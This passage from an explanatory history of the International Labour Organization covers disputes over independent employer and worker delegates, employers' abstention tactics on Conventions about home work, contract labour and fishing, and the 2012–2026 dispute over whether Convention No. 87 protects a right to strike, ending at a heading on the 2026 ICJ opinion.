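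Supporters of seating the Soviet employers' delegates first cited the ILO Constitution. Article 3 requires agreement with employers' organisations "if such organizations exist". Where none existed, a government could make its own choice, and nothing in the Constitution limited the employers' seat to owners of private firms. By the 1950s the state owned coal, railways and electricity in both Britain and France, and the managers of those industries bargained with unions, set rotas and dismissed people much as private managers did. Soviet factory directors did many of the same things. Defenders of universal membership added that the ILO had admitted the Soviet Union knowing what kind of economy it had. They argued that refusing half of its delegation afterwards would change the terms of membership and cut the ILO off from a very large number of workers.

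The employers answered that the seat was meant for someone independent of the government. Private employers could vote against their governments, and often did, but a Soviet manager owed his post to the state and would vote with its government delegates. They also objected that the Employers' Group agrees its position in private before it negotiates with workers and governments, which it could hardly do with an agent of one of those governments in the room.

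Both sides were partly right. Soviet managers were employers in the sense that they ran enterprises and dealt with the workforce, but not in the sense of having an interest separate from the state's. The 2:1:1 rule depends on the second meaning, since giving employers a quarter of the votes makes sense only if governments do not already control those employers.

The table uses today's membership to estimate how much damage such delegates could do. It assumes full attendance, so adopting a Convention takes 499 of the 748 votes. If a government directs its state's employer and worker delegates, the table counts all four of the state's votes as government votes.

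| States whose governments direct all four delegates | Votes that governments control | Further votes governments need to adopt a Convention | Independent employer votes | Further votes independent employers need to block one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 374 | 125 | 187 | 63 |
| 30 | 434 | 65 | 157 | 93 |
| 63 | 500 | 0 | 124 | 126 |

Once about a third of member governments control their countries' employer and worker delegates, governments that vote together can adopt a treaty without the vote of any independent employer or worker. The communist states of the 1950s made up far less than a third of the membership, so they did not pose this danger by themselves. But any other government could use the precedent, including those of the many one-party states that would soon gain independence.

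### The McNair inquiry and the Ago system

In 1955 the Governing Body asked a committee of three outsiders to find out how free employers' and workers' organisations were from government control. Lord McNair, a former president of the International Court of Justice, chaired it, and the other two members came from Mexico and Pakistan. The committee, which reported in 1956, had to consider the ILO's membership in general, so it could not treat the Soviet bloc as a special case. It also had to deal with the fact that governments owned industries and put pressure on unions in many countries outside the bloc.

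The committee found that in the Soviet system neither managers nor unions were independent of the state and the ruling party. This supported the employers' factual claims but did not settle who should be seated, because the Governing Body had asked for a factual inquiry and the Constitution did not make independence a condition of admission. Adding that condition would have required an amendment ratified by two-thirds of the members, and it would have threatened the seats of many non-communist countries as well.

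Meanwhile, the Employers' Group refused to give the communist delegates voting places on committees, as the Workers' Group had done with the Italians. The communist delegates complained that the Conference had accepted their credentials and that a private caucus was now taking away most of the value of their seats. They had a point, because a delegate without a place on a committee can vote only on the finished text.

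In 1959 the Conference adopted a compromise known at the ILO as the Ago system, after Roberto Ago, an Italian professor of international law who represented his government on the Governing Body and led the committee that produced it. Each group still chose its own committee members, but a delegate whom the group had left out could appeal to an independent board, which could add a few excluded delegates to a committee as voting members. The Employers' Group opposed this as an attack on its right to choose its own spokesmen, but remained in the ILO.

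By a rough calculation, the employers gave up little voting strength. If a committee had 30 employer members and the board added two state managers, the two would hold one-sixteenth of the employers' votes, or about 2 per cent of the committee's total, because the three groups have equal weight. In a close vote 2 per cent can matter, but the employers objected more to sitting with people they had refused, and they lost on that point. The Ago system treated the seat as belonging to the state's delegation, but it let the employers' group elect its own officers and agree a common line without the newcomers.

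### The American notice of withdrawal

American unions and employers never really accepted this settlement. In 1970 Congress withheld the country's contributions after the Director-General gave a senior post to a Soviet official. When the Conference admitted observers from the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) in June 1975, George Meany, president of the American union federation AFL-CIO, lost patience with the ILO.

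Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, made clear to the UN Secretary-General, Kurt Waldheim, that the pressure to withdraw came from the American labour movement. When Waldheim told him in September 1975 that withdrawal would harm the whole UN system, Kissinger replied that the movement was "not used to losing" and that Meany was "up in arms". He expected the unions to force the issue in Congress if the government did not give notice of withdrawal (US State Department, *Memorandum of Conversation, New York, September 22, 1975*, 1975). In October Kissinger and the Secretaries of Commerce and Labor unanimously advised President Ford to give notice, and Ford agreed, according to the US State Department's *Issues of Representation in International Organizations*.

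The Constitution required two years' notice. Kissinger's letter is usually dated 5 November 1975, and he informed the Director-General, Francis Blanchard, on 6 November, which explains why official papers give both dates. The letter set out four complaints:

- the erosion of tripartite representation
- a selective concern for human rights
- disregard of due process
- the growing politicisation of the organisation

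On the first of these, Kissinger conceded that the ILO's founders had assumed unions and employers would be independent, that this was no longer true in most countries, and that no reform would restore the conditions of 1919. But the United States would not accept employers' and workers' groups dominated by governments. The employers had made the same argument in the 1950s, but the chief complaint now came from a union federation and applied to many more states.

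Tripartism may have been only part of the reason for the decision. White House staff expected reporters to ask whether the real reason was Meany's anger about the PLO. Their press guidance, held by the Ford Library, suggested referring to the grounds in the letter and adding that the notice was "not irrevocable". In a brief called *The United States and the ILO*, British officials said they thought the PLO's admission had triggered a discontent that the administration, Congress and above all the AFL-CIO had been voicing for years. That seems about right, because the unions had tolerated for two decades Soviet delegates whom they regarded as frauds, and became much less patient when those delegates began to help carry votes that the unions cared about.

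The government presented the notice as a way to bargain. The letter stated that the United States "does not desire to leave the ILO", according to a presidential text in the American Presidency Project's archive. In January 1976 Ford sent Laurence Silberman, a lawyer experienced in labour policy and diplomacy, to discuss the ILO with European governments. Ford's *Letter to Ambassador Laurence H. Silberman* (1976), also held by the American Presidency Project, again listed the erosion of the tripartite principle first among his concerns. A cabinet-level committee, in which the AFL-CIO and the US Chamber of Commerce took part, kept the matter under review.

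On 1 November 1977 President Carter announced that the United States would leave, and the withdrawal took effect a few days later. He did so against the wishes of his foreign policy advisers. The AFL-CIO and the Chamber of Commerce, which filled the American worker and employer seats, were still dissatisfied after the two-year notice period and had wanted to leave.

### What the departure cost

The United States paid a quarter of the ILO's budget. Its share was $11 million in 1975, according to the US State Department's *Future Relations with the International Labor Organization (ILO)*. By June 1978 the ILO was losing $20 million a year, according to *Death of the ILO*, an opinion piece in the Spectator (Moonman, 1978). These figures imply that the annual budget had grown from about $44 million to about $80 million. Moonman visited Geneva and found delegations demoralised and afraid that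 other countries would also leave. He was a critic who thought that political manipulators had taken over the ILO, which may have influenced how he described the mood.

No voting rule could have prevented the American withdrawal. The Americans had four votes in a Conference of well over a hundred member states, less than 1 per cent of the total, and no veto. Their money gave them far more influence than their votes did, but they could use that influence only by threatening to leave. The private delegates could not have stayed without their government, because only states are members, so an American employer who disagreed with the withdrawal would still have lost his vote.

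The United States returned in February 1980. Carter explained that other members had strengthened the independence of employer and worker delegates, reinforced due process and made the ILO less political. The Conference had also allowed wider use of secret ballots, which help delegates from authoritarian countries vote against their governments without being found out. Nobody had expelled the Soviet managers, and the membership was much the same as before, but individual delegates were better protected and the ILO had made a run of decisions more to the Americans' liking. It is hard to judge whether the withdrawal caused these changes, because western governments, employers and unions had their own reasons for wanting them.

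### How the Credentials Committee handles objections now

Most objections filed with the Credentials Committee come from a union or employers' federation that thinks its government has passed it over. Objectors must file in the first days of the Conference and give their names. The committee asks the government to reply and may question both sides. It also handles complaints that a government has left a seat empty or failed to pay a delegate's travel costs, because a government can also silence a critic by not paying for the trip.

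If the committee finds fault, it may propose that the Conference refuse the delegate, but it rarely does. More often the delegate keeps the vote, and the committee criticises the government and asks it to do better next time. It can also have the government report back to the following session.

India received this milder treatment in June 2025, according to People's Democracy's *Multi Polarity Underpins the ILC Meeting*. The committee found that the government had breached article 3, and the Conference advised the government to comply in future with the paragraph on agreement with the most representative organisations. People's Democracy is not a neutral source, since it is the weekly of the Communist Party of India (Marxist), which opposes the government and has close ties to one of the country's union federations. But the outcome it reports is typical. Findings of a breach usually leave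 the year's delegation in place, so a government can seat a friendly worker delegate for one important vote and receive only a reprimand.

The older question, raised over Italy, came up again over Belarus in June 2026. IndustriALL, a global federation of unions in mining, energy and manufacturing, reported that the Credentials Committee faced questions about the legitimacy of the official Belarusian delegation. On 4 June, union delegates demonstrated outside the Palace of Nations in Geneva with Aliaksandr Yarashuk, the president of the independent union confederation BKDP, who had spent three and a half years in prison. A Belarusian court had dissolved the BKDP in 2022, so a count of lawful union members would favour the federation that the state tolerates, whatever workers think of it.

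### The tests of independence

The Constitution does not define an independent delegate, and the tests that grew out of these disputes vary considerably in strength. The duty to consult is the strongest. Since 1922, a government has had to approach all the most representative organisations and make a real attempt to get them to agree. It cannot defend its choice merely by showing that the chosen organisation is large.

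Convention No. 87, adopted in 1948, gives workers and employers the right to set up and join organisations of their own choosing without prior authorisation, and bars public authorities from interfering. The Workers' Group had no such standard when it objected to Rossoni. Membership figures are very weak evidence of support for an organisation if the government has banned the alternatives or made membership a condition of getting work.

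A delegate must also be able to vote against the government. A secret ballot helps, but the Conference cannot see what instructions a delegate received before leaving home. It has to judge the delegate's independence from signs such as who pays the delegate's salary, who can dismiss the leaders of the delegate's organisation, and whether that organisation has ever opposed the government on an important issue.

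A manager of a state enterprise may fill an employer's seat, because the employers failed in the 1950s to make private ownership a requirement. The same reasoning would cover a state-directed AI developer. The Employers' Group can keep such a delegate out of its leadership and private meetings, but it cannot take away the delegate's vote in the plenary.

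## When employers withheld their votes: home work, contract labour and fishing

The fight over employers' seats mattered because employers' votes can help block a Convention. At full attendance, blocking one takes 250 votes, 63 more than the 187 employer delegates have. If every worker delegate votes yes, the other 63 must come from government delegates, which is about 17 per cent of them, or both delegates from 32 states.

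The proportion barely changes with the size of the membership. Employers hold a quarter of the votes and need just over a third, so they are short by about a twelfth of all votes, or a sixth of the governments' votes.

### Voting no and not voting

Because attendance is never full, opponents can also stop a text by withholding their votes. The quorum is half the delegates entitled to vote, and only votes for and against count towards it. Delegates who abstain or stay out of the room can therefore void a ballot. In the statistical study *Decision-Making on ILO Conventions and Recommendations*, the German economist Boockmann (2000) concluded that abstaining can be as effective as voting no, or more so.

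Which works better depends on how many other delegates fail to vote, perhaps because they have lost interest or gone home early. Suppose 600 delegates are registered, 150 of them employers, and everyone who is not an opponent either votes yes or does not vote.

| Other delegates who do not vote | Opponents needed if they vote no | Opponents needed if they abstain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 201 | 301 |
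| 100 | 167 | 201 |
| 150 | 151 | 151 |
| 200 | 134 | 101 |
| 250 | 117 | 51 |

When everyone else votes, abstaining is a much weaker way to defeat a text than voting no. The two methods take the same number of people when a quarter of all delegates are missing, and abstaining takes fewer when more are missing. With 200 others missing, the employers could defeat a text by abstaining, without any government's help, even if 49 of their 150 delegates voted yes.

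Abstaining is also risky, because opponents have to guess how many others will withhold their votes. If too few do, the opponents have given up votes that might have kept the text from reaching a two-thirds majority.

### Home work, 1996

The Home Work Convention covered people who work for an employer in their own homes, often sewing garments. Almost all were women, and governments knew very little about them. The Irish Times' *New ILO convention on homeworking will have no immediate effect here* gave an official count of 1,727 registered homeworkers in the Republic of Ireland, but a women's meeting that month had heard there were 4,000 in Galway city alone.

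Employers did not want a treaty on home work. *Uncertainty over Home Work Convention* (Raghavan, 1996) reports that they proposed an amendment in the committee that would have left only a Recommendation, but lost. They then refused to help frame the Convention. The committee could continue without them because its quorum is only two-fifths of the voting power and employers hold a third. To void a committee vote by abstaining, they would have needed about four-fifths of the government votes to be withheld as well.

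On the eve of the plenary vote, Raghavan wrote in *Home Work Convention Read for Vote at ILC* (1996) that it was unclear whether employers would join with some governments to deny the Convention the majority it needed. The employers abstained as a bloc. The Convention passed by 246 votes to 14 (ILO, *Home Work Convention, 1996 and Recommendation Concerning Home Work*, 1996), with roughly 150 abstentions.

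If the employers abstained to defeat the Convention, they may have chosen the wrong method. With 246 votes in favour, 124 votes against would have defeated it, so it would have failed if about 110 of the abstaining delegates had voted no. The abstentions probably came close to denying the vote a quorum too. Boockmann put average attendance between 1974 and 1997 at 496 delegates, which implies a quorum of 248. If 1996 was an average year, the 260 valid votes exceeded it by only twelve. The employers may instead have expected to lose and abstained to record their disagreement without opposing a treaty for poorly paid women.

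The Convention came into force on 22 April 2000, according to the ILO's *C177 Home Work Convention 1996* (1996). A Convention normally takes effect a year after its second ratification, so the second ratification must have come almost three years after the Convention was adopted. Only a small minority of members has ratified it since.

### Contract labour, 1998

Employers had a clearer success with contract labour. The proposed standard concerned people who depend on a firm for work much as employees do, but whom the firm treats as independent contractors or hires through another company. The Conference discussed it in 1997 and again in 1998, but failed to adopt it.

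The two sides explained their positions five years later, in the ILO's *Report of the Committee on the Employment Relationship* (2003). Andrew Finlay of Canada, speaking for the employers, blamed problems of concept, definition and language, and concluded that contract labour was unsuitable for an international standard. His group had feared that the text would create a third category of worker, between employee and self-employed, and so interfere with ordinary commercial contracts. Ebrahim Patel of South Africa, speaking for the workers, replied that many millions of dependent workers lacked minimum wages, paid leave or social security, and that the legal tests for recognising an employee were much the same everywhere.

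Finlay described 1998 as a failure to reach consensus, and nothing in either account suggests that employers won a vote in the plenary. They did not need to win one, because they have a third of the votes in committee and can defeat any clause there with the support of about half of the governments. Governments can easily doubt a text whose central term nobody can define.

In committee, unlike in the plenary, a group can vote at full strength after most of its members have gone home, as long as the remaining members are present for the vote. When the 2003 committee opened, each of its 96 government members had 315 votes, each of the 54 employers 560 and each of the 70 workers 432, so every group had 30,240 votes in total. Near the end only nine worker members were left, and each of them had 2,507 votes.

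In 1998 the Conference asked the Governing Body to bring the subject back, and the Office commissioned 39 national studies. Experts from the three groups met in May 2000, and the Conference held a general discussion in 2003. Most of the governments that made opening statements that year accepted that the problem was real and large. The outcome, nine years after the first discussion, was the ILO's *Recommendation concerning the employment relationship* (2006), which no state can ratify. Employers had therefore avoided a binding treaty but had not kept the subject off the agenda.

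### Fishing, 2005

The fishing Convention failed in the plenary, after a committee had agreed the whole text without taking a vote. It would have replaced standards that covered about a tenth of the world's fishing workers with one that covered more than nine-tenths, most of them on small boats in developing countries. On 15 June 2005 the committee's reporter told the Conference he was confident the vote would be unanimous.

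The next day 288 delegates voted for the Convention and 8 against. The total was one vote short of the quorum of 297. These figures come from Mathew's *A Lost Opportunity* (2005), written for the International Collective in Support of Fishworkers (ICSF), which campaigned for the Convention. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) also described the ballot as one vote short in *ILO Fisheries vote 'a victory for embattled crews'* (2007). Votes against also counted towards the quorum, so if one abstaining employer had voted against the Convention, it would have passed by 288 to 9.

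Brightmine's *ILO Conference debates global employment issues* (2005), a report for personnel managers, gives the number of abstentions as 139 and attributes the Convention's failure to a missed two-thirds majority, which it puts at 290 votes. That is two-thirds of 435, the total including abstentions, but the ILO excludes abstentions when it calculates the majority. Of the votes that counted, 97 per cent were in favour. The ILO's own press release (2005) instead attributed the failure to the lack of a quorum.

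Brightmine's figure of 290 would have applied if all 139 abstaining delegates had voted no. The Convention would then have had 288 votes out of 435 and failed by two. So the opponents had just enough people to defeat it by either abstaining or voting no, but voting no would have required nearly all of them to oppose a treaty for fishing crews on the record, which was much harder for a hesitant government than abstaining.

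Employers could not have invalidated the ballot alone. Mathew counted 25 developing-country governments that abstained, including China, India, Indonesia and Vietnam, and four industrialised ones (Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States). If each government abstained with both its votes, they account for 58 of the 139 abstentions, and most of the other 81 must have been employers. If those governments had voted, even against the text, the ballot would have been valid with 57 votes to spare. The quorum also implies that about 594 delegates were entitled to vote, so about 159 of them, or 27 per cent, did not take part, which is just above the level at which abstaining becomes a better way to block a text than voting against it.

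Governments abstained for various reasons. The draft imposed stricter rules on longer vessels and let states measure a vessel by gross tonnage, its internal volume, instead of length. Japan objected to the conversion figures and to the detailed rules on crew accommodation, and China, Indonesia and South Korea seem to have shared its doubts about tonnage. Some federal states did not know how they could apply the text in waters their provinces controlled. Mathew thought several other governments had no view of their own and followed the employers. He was not a neutral judge of their motives, but he admitted that he could find no coherent reason for some of the abstentions.

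The employers' spokeswoman, Rose Karikari Anang, who represented Ghana's industrial fishing fleet, had called the text too rigid for small-scale fishing in poor countries. Employers also feared that few states would ratify it. Mathew replied that the owners of large vessels were using small ones as an excuse. He had some evidence, since representatives of small-scale fishers from Chile, India and Senegal had told a meeting in Geneva two days before the vote that they wanted the Convention. ICSF had organised the meeting and presumably chosen the speakers, but the employers' claim to speak for small boats was at least as weak.

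The Recommendation meant to supplement the failed treaty almost certainly passed, although ICSF's *The Price Of Imprudence* treats both texts as defeated. Brightmine reports 292 votes for, 8 against and 135 abstentions. The votes for and against add up to 300, three more than the quorum. With abstentions the total is again 435, so four delegates seem to have switched from abstaining to voting yes.

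Boockmann found two earlier cases of a text agreed in committee failing for lack of a quorum, though ICSF doubted there had been any. Both were Recommendations. One, on shorter working hours, failed in 1961, but the Conference adopted it a year later. The other, on social security for foreign workers, failed in 1962. Boockmann found no Convention that failed at the final vote between 1960 and 1997.

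Worker delegates proposed counting declared abstentions towards the quorum, and in 1986 the Conference included this rule in the constitutional amendment that would also abolish the permanent government seats in the Governing Body. Under that rule, the 2005 ballot would have had 435 votes towards a quorum of 297, and the Convention would have passed. Opponents could still have walked out, but a walkout is more conspicuous and harder to organise. The amendment is not in force, so opponents can still deny a Convention its quorum by abstaining.

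### What changed by 2007

Workers and employers negotiated after the defeat, and at a round table in December 2006 they moved towards a package that both could support. The committee of 2007 needed 11 sittings, compared with 16 two years earlier, and kept most of the old text. Mathew (2007), in *Fishing convention*, describes four main changes:

- The tonnage figures equivalent to lengths of 15, 24 and 45 metres became more lenient, as Japan had wanted. Employers, workers and several mostly Asian governments proposed this together.
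- States with weak institutions could phase in some duties with no fixed deadline. These included medical certificates, crew lists, written contracts, risk assessments and protection against injury at work.
- New rules covered private employment agencies that supply crews, with the vessel's owner still responsible in the end.
- A skipper could suspend the hours of rest in an emergency until the situation returned to normal.

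The second and most significant concession was meant for smaller boats working near home. According to Mathew, it covered boats that were under 24 metres long, made trips of less than a week, fished within 200 nautical miles of the coast or over the continental shelf, and were not subject to inspection in foreign ports.

On 14 June 2007 the Conference adopted the new Convention by 437 votes to 2, with 22 abstentions and a quorum of 296. The two votes against came from the employers of South Korea and Fiji. China, India, Japan and the United States now voted in favour, as did five governments that Mathew lists as opponents in 2005: Egypt, Estonia, Myanmar, Niger and Seychelles. Indonesia, Mexico and the Philippines still abstained. Peru, which had voted for the stricter text, abstained on the looser one. The new Recommendation passed by 443 votes to none, with 19 abstentions.

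### How delegates vote

These three cases are exceptional. Boockmann examined the final votes on all 67 Conventions the Conference adopted from 1960 to 1997, using the published record of each delegate's vote. About 90 per cent of delegates voted yes until the 1980s. That share fell to 80 per cent in the 1990s, while votes against rose to 5 per cent, mainly because of two Conventions, one on workers' claims when an employer goes bankrupt and one on part-time work.

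Worker delegates almost never voted against a Convention and government delegates seldom did, but about one employer vote in ten was a no. Governments that disliked a text were much more likely to abstain than to vote no. No Eastern bloc delegate, whether from government, management or unions, voted against any Convention between 1960 and 1989, as one would expect if the ruling party had settled the matter beforehand.

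In *Nongovernmental voters in international organizations*, Koenig-Archibugi analysed delegates' individual choices in 159 votes between 1966 and 2006 to see whether they sided with their country or their group. Workers formed a very cohesive bloc, usually more united than the delegates of a single country. Employers were more often divided. Delegations from democracies tended to split more than others, even after he allowed for other political and economic differences.

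Because of those divisions, employers need more than 63 government delegates to block a Convention. If one employer in five votes yes at full attendance, the other 150 need 100 government delegates, or 27 per cent, to vote with them. Workers do not have this problem, and they rarely want to block a Convention.

Governments' votes are harder to explain, because a government can vote for a Convention without consequence and then decline to ratify it. ZEW's *The International Labour Organisation (ILO) as an international negotiation system* describes a research project in which Boockmann studied this question. He used roll calls on the final passage of Conventions from 1977 to 1995 and relied on the quorum rule, under which declaring an abstention has the same effect on the result as staying away. If delegates cared only about the result, they would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

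His statistical model, a multinomial logit, estimates how a delegate's circumstances change the probability of each available choice, allowing for lasting differences between countries that the data do not capture. The results clearly rejected the idea that government delegates vote only to affect the outcome. These delegates also seem to care how their votes look to others. This fits the fishing ballot, in which many governments helped defeat a treaty but very few voted against it.

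His earlier counts suggest the same. The share of delegates who stayed away was fairly constant across most subjects, while the share who openly abstained varied enormously. Absence was highest on Conventions for special groups such as seafarers, which were not especially controversial, so much of it probably came from lack of interest. The absence of these uninterested delegates makes the tactic possible, even though they were not trying to prevent a quorum.

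### Does employer support bring ratifications?

Employers defend their resistance by arguing that few states will ratify a treaty that employers cannot accept. The evidence for this is mixed. Boockmann estimated the probability that a member state had ratified a Convention within a given time of its adoption, leaving out states that joined later. It was 16.6 per cent after ten years and 25.3 per cent after twenty-five. For human rights Conventions, it was 49.4 per cent after twenty-five years. He analysed votes and ratifications separately, but comparing the results by subject gives an indirect test of the employers' argument.

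| Subject of the Conventions | Votes against | Ratification compared with other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Few | Higher |
| Employment policy | Some | Higher |
| Working conditions, except health and safety | Most | Lower |
| Health and safety | Few | Lower |
| Social security | Few | Lower |

Employment Conventions have been ratified more widely than health and safety Conventions, the opposite of what we would expect if employer opposition were the main obstacle. The comparison is rough, since the votes begin in 1960 and the ratifications go back to 1919, but it gives little support to the employers' argument.

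Boockmann (2000), in *The Ratification of ILO Conventions*, found that ratification in industrialised countries depended on domestic politics, including the preferences of governments and trade unions, while in developing countries only the economic cost had a measurable effect. Employers may oppose a Convention because it is expensive, the same reason a poor country declines to ratify it. Their votes would then help to predict ratification without causing it, and winning employers over would bring more ratifications only if it made the Convention cheaper to apply.

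The fishing Convention's ratification record is disappointing for the employers' side. Nearly every employer who voted in 2007 supported the Convention. It needed only ten ratifications, eight of them from coastal states, to come into force a year after the tenth, but it did not do so until 16 November 2017, more than ten years after its adoption. The encyclopedia entry *Work in Fishing Convention, 2007* lists 25 parties as of early 2026, about 13 per cent of the ILO's members. A low figure was likely, because fishing matters little to some states and industrialised countries had been ratifying fewer Conventions of every kind. Still, the employers had objected in 2005 that the text would not be widely ratified, and the version they accepted has not been widely ratified either.

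### Obstruction or useful consent

Critics argue that employers use their votes to weaken or block standards. Contract labour supports this criticism best, because employers opposed a binding standard, the ILO did not adopt one, and the eventual Recommendation imposed nothing on them. In fishing, the employers' abstentions delayed the new standard by two years and led to the removal of deadlines for some basic protections. ICSF warned Asian governments that siding with employers might backfire, because rich countries that buy their fish could one day impose stricter labour rules of their own.

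Employers can answer that the fishing text improved. The 2005 tonnage figures fitted Asian vessels badly, and the workers joined in proposing new ones. The revised Convention won 149 more votes than the 2005 text, including those of several countries with very large fleets. A majority that can ignore employers has little reason to look for such mistakes, and the committee that agreed to the faulty figures in 2005 either did not notice or did not mind how many governments disliked them.

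The threat to withhold votes may also help delegates reach agreement. The South African employers' delegate who helped lead the 1998 committee on child labour, quoted by Boockmann, said that consensus requires the parties to hold back their positions and test possible deals in private. Boockmann suggests that majority voting still helps them reach consensus, because a group that pushes too hard risks being outvoted. The quorum puts similar pressure on the majority, which has to keep enough reluctant delegates willing to vote.

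The argument for consent is strongest for the tonnage figures, which corrected a technical fault, and weakest for the missing deadlines, which moved a burden from states and boat owners to crews. Supporters of the Convention often said it would benefit 30 million fishers. Mathew thought 17 million was more defensible, and that the 340,000 who worked on vessels longer than 24 metres were the most certain to gain.

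## The dispute over the right to strike, 2012 to 2026

Employers and workers also sit on some of the bodies that check whether states comply with the Conventions they have ratified. From 2012 to 2026 the two groups disagreed there over whether Convention No. 87, the 1948 treaty on freedom of association, protects a right to strike. The Convention does not mention strikes. According to PBS's *International Court of Justice says workers’ right to strike is protected*, Convention No. 87 is one of ten the ILO classes as fundamental, and 158 countries, not including the United States, have ratified it.

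### How the ILO checks on states

Supervision starts with reports from governments. A state reports every three years on each fundamental Convention it has ratified, and less often on most others. It must send copies of its reports to its main employers' and workers' organisations, which may comment. A union can therefore point out if its government does not enforce a law described in the report.

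The reports and comments go to the Committee of Experts, which dates from 1926. Its 20 members are lawyers whom the Governing Body appoints as individuals, so employers and workers help choose them but do not sit on the committee. According to the International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), the experts' comments are either "direct requests", which raise a technical point or ask for information, or "observations", which criticise a serious failure to apply the Convention. The experts also publish General Surveys, which compare law and practice across member states.

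Each June the Conference's Committee on the Application of Standards, which includes all three groups, picks about two dozen of the observations for discussion. By custom, the employers and workers negotiate the list of cases between themselves, and governments stay out of the choice because any of them might be on the list. Each government on the list has to explain itself in public and take questions from members of all three groups. The committee then adopts conclusions, customarily by consensus, and sends them to the plenary.

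Employers' and workers' organisations can also start proceedings themselves. Under article 24 of the ILO Constitution, they may make a "representation" that a state is not applying a Convention it has ratified. Under article 26, any delegate to the Conference, including an employer or worker delegate, may file a "complaint" against such a state, as may another state that has ratified the same Convention. The Governing Body can then appoint a Commission of Inquiry. Delegates' complaints led to inquiries into Greece and Poland, and in 2015 a group of employer delegates filed a complaint against Venezuela, partly under Convention No. 87. A government that rejects a commission's recommendations can take the case to the International Court of Justice. If the government fails to carry out the recommendations, the Governing Body can recommend action to the Conference.

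Most complaints about union rights go to the Committee on Freedom of Association, which the Governing Body set up in 1951. Its 18 members come in equal numbers from the three groups but serve as individuals.

### What the employers objected to

The supervisory bodies came gradually to the view that Convention No. 87 protects strikes. In 1952 the Committee on Freedom of Association, in a complaint about Jamaica, then a British colony, called the right to strike an essential part of union rights, but did not base it on the Convention. In 1959 the Committee of Experts thought a ban on strikes might breach the Convention. By 1992 the experts had no doubt, since Article 3 gives workers' organisations the right "to organise their administration and activities", and they counted strikes among those activities. Five Commissions of Inquiry between 1971 and 2023 also read the Convention as protecting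 strikes.

Employers began to challenge this view in the Committee on Standards in 1989. They may have tolerated it until then because the inquiries had concerned communist Poland and Greece under military rule. But the experts had also developed principles on when a government may restrict a strike, and these affected employers in democracies.

The employers denied that the Convention covers strikes. They also argued that the experts had no authority to interpret it, because article 37 of the ILO Constitution refers disputes over interpretation to the International Court of Justice. The employers could be right about the experts' authority even if they were wrong about strikes. But experts can hardly judge whether a state is applying a treaty without deciding what the treaty means.

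### The breakdown of 2012 and the truce of 2015

In their General Survey for 2012, the experts covered the fundamental Conventions and set out their principles on strikes. At the Conference that June, the employers called the experts' comments on strikes illegitimate and refused to discuss any case that concerned Convention No. 87 or referred to a right to strike. The workers strongly disagreed. The two groups could not settle on a list of cases, so the Committee on Standards examined none that year, including any that might have required governments to answer for forced labour or child labour.

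The employers had prevailed without a vote. The workers and just over half of the governments could have outvoted them in committee and adopted a list, but they did not try. Conclusions that employers had rejected would have carried less weight in the countries concerned, and a vote would have let governments help decide which of them had to face questions.

In 2013 the employers asked the experts to state in their reports that their views were not binding and that the ILO's three-party bodies had not approved them. The Committee on Standards resumed examining cases, but since 2012 its conclusions on Convention No. 87 have not addressed the right to strike.

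In March 2014 the Governing Body welcomed by consensus the experts' own account of their mandate, which the ILO's *Introductory Note* (2023) reproduces. The experts accepted that their opinions were "non-binding", as the employers wanted, but also wrote that they "must determine the legal scope, content and meaning" of Conventions, a role the employers disputed. The compromise broke down three months later, when the Conference's Committee on Standards failed to agree on conclusions in most of its cases.

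Employers and workers reached a partial truce in February 2015. In a joint statement, they recognised that both may take industrial action to support their legitimate interests, but they did not say that this right came from Convention No. 87. The same day, the governments on the Governing Body declared that freedom of association "cannot be fully realized" without a right to strike. In the passage the Court later quoted, they did not say that the Convention contains that right either.

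The truce let the Conference's Committee on Standards work normally on other subjects. The experts kept commenting on strike laws, and the Committee on Freedom of Association kept hearing complaints about them. Governments that suppressed strikes therefore still received written criticism from the ILO, but no longer faced conclusions about strikes from the Committee on Standards.

### The vote of November 2023

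The workers eventually decided to go to court. The IOE reported in a newsletter that the chair called for a vote on the issue at a Governing Body session in early 2023, but Sweden, speaking for the European Union, took up a request from employers and many governments to postpone it.

On 12 July the workers' leader on the Governing Body formally asked for a referral to the International Court of Justice. Thirty-six governments supported the request: the 27 members of the European Union, Iceland, Norway, Angola, Argentina, Barbados, Brazil, Colombia, Ecuador and South Africa. The employers replied that the workers had not followed the procedure for setting the agenda. But the Constitution allows sixteen members of the Governing Body to require a special meeting, and the Governing Body's standing orders allow twelve members of the Workers' Group to do so alone. All fourteen worker members signed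 a request for such a meeting. In September all fourteen employer members used the same standing order to demand a meeting on their own proposal for a new standard on strikes at the 2024 Conference.

The choice of forum mattered to both sides. Employers have no vote in the Court, but at the Conference they could help to block a new standard, and states could decline to ratify one that passed. The International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC, 2023), the worldwide federation of national unions, did not regard the requests as equivalent, because only the workers were using the Constitution's procedure for settling a dispute over interpretation.

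On 10 November the Governing Body voted to ask the Court for an advisory opinion, by 33 votes to 21 with 2 abstentions. The totals do not show how each group voted. If, as is likely, all 14 workers voted for and all 14 employers against, governments split 19 to 7 with 2 abstaining. If six governments had switched from for to against, the vote would have tied and the resolution would have failed. The next day the Governing Body declined to put the employers' proposal on the 2024 agenda and agreed to consider further action once it had the Court's opinion.

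The ILO had only once before asked the Court or its predecessor to interpret a labour Convention, according to The Geneva Observer's *Showdown between workers and employers at the ILO*. The earlier case, from 1932, concerned women's night work.

In their original letter, the workers had also asked whether the experts were competent to derive a right to strike from the Convention and to specify its limits. The resolution's sponsors removed this question before the vote. That probably made the referral easier for hesitant governments to support, but it also meant the Court would not rule directly on half of what the employers had been disputing since 1989.

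### The hearings

The Court invited six international organisations of employers, workers and cooperatives to take part, including the IOE and the ITUC. Its predecessor had also heard union federations in the Dutch case of 1922. Britain and the United States each withdrew their written statements after a change of government, Britain in October 2024 and the United States in September 2025. Britain still took part in the hearings of October 2025, where 18 states and five organisations spoke over three days.

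Harold Koh, a Yale law professor representing the ITUC, warned the judges that if the unions lost, national employers' groups would "contest the right to strike country by country". Roberto Suárez Santos, the IOE's secretary-general, argued that the Convention "neither explicitly nor implicitly" covers strikes. Free Malaysia Today's *Top UN court says right to strike protected in key labour treaty* (2026) quotes both men. Among the participating states, Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland shared the employers' view of the Convention.

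One participant asked the Court not to answer, because employers and workers had not both agreed to let it settle their dispute and because an answer might damage dialogue between them. The judges unanimously decided to answer. They noted that the two groups had already made sustained efforts to agree and that the ILO Constitution does not require members to exhaust internal procedures first.

### The opinion of 21 May 2026

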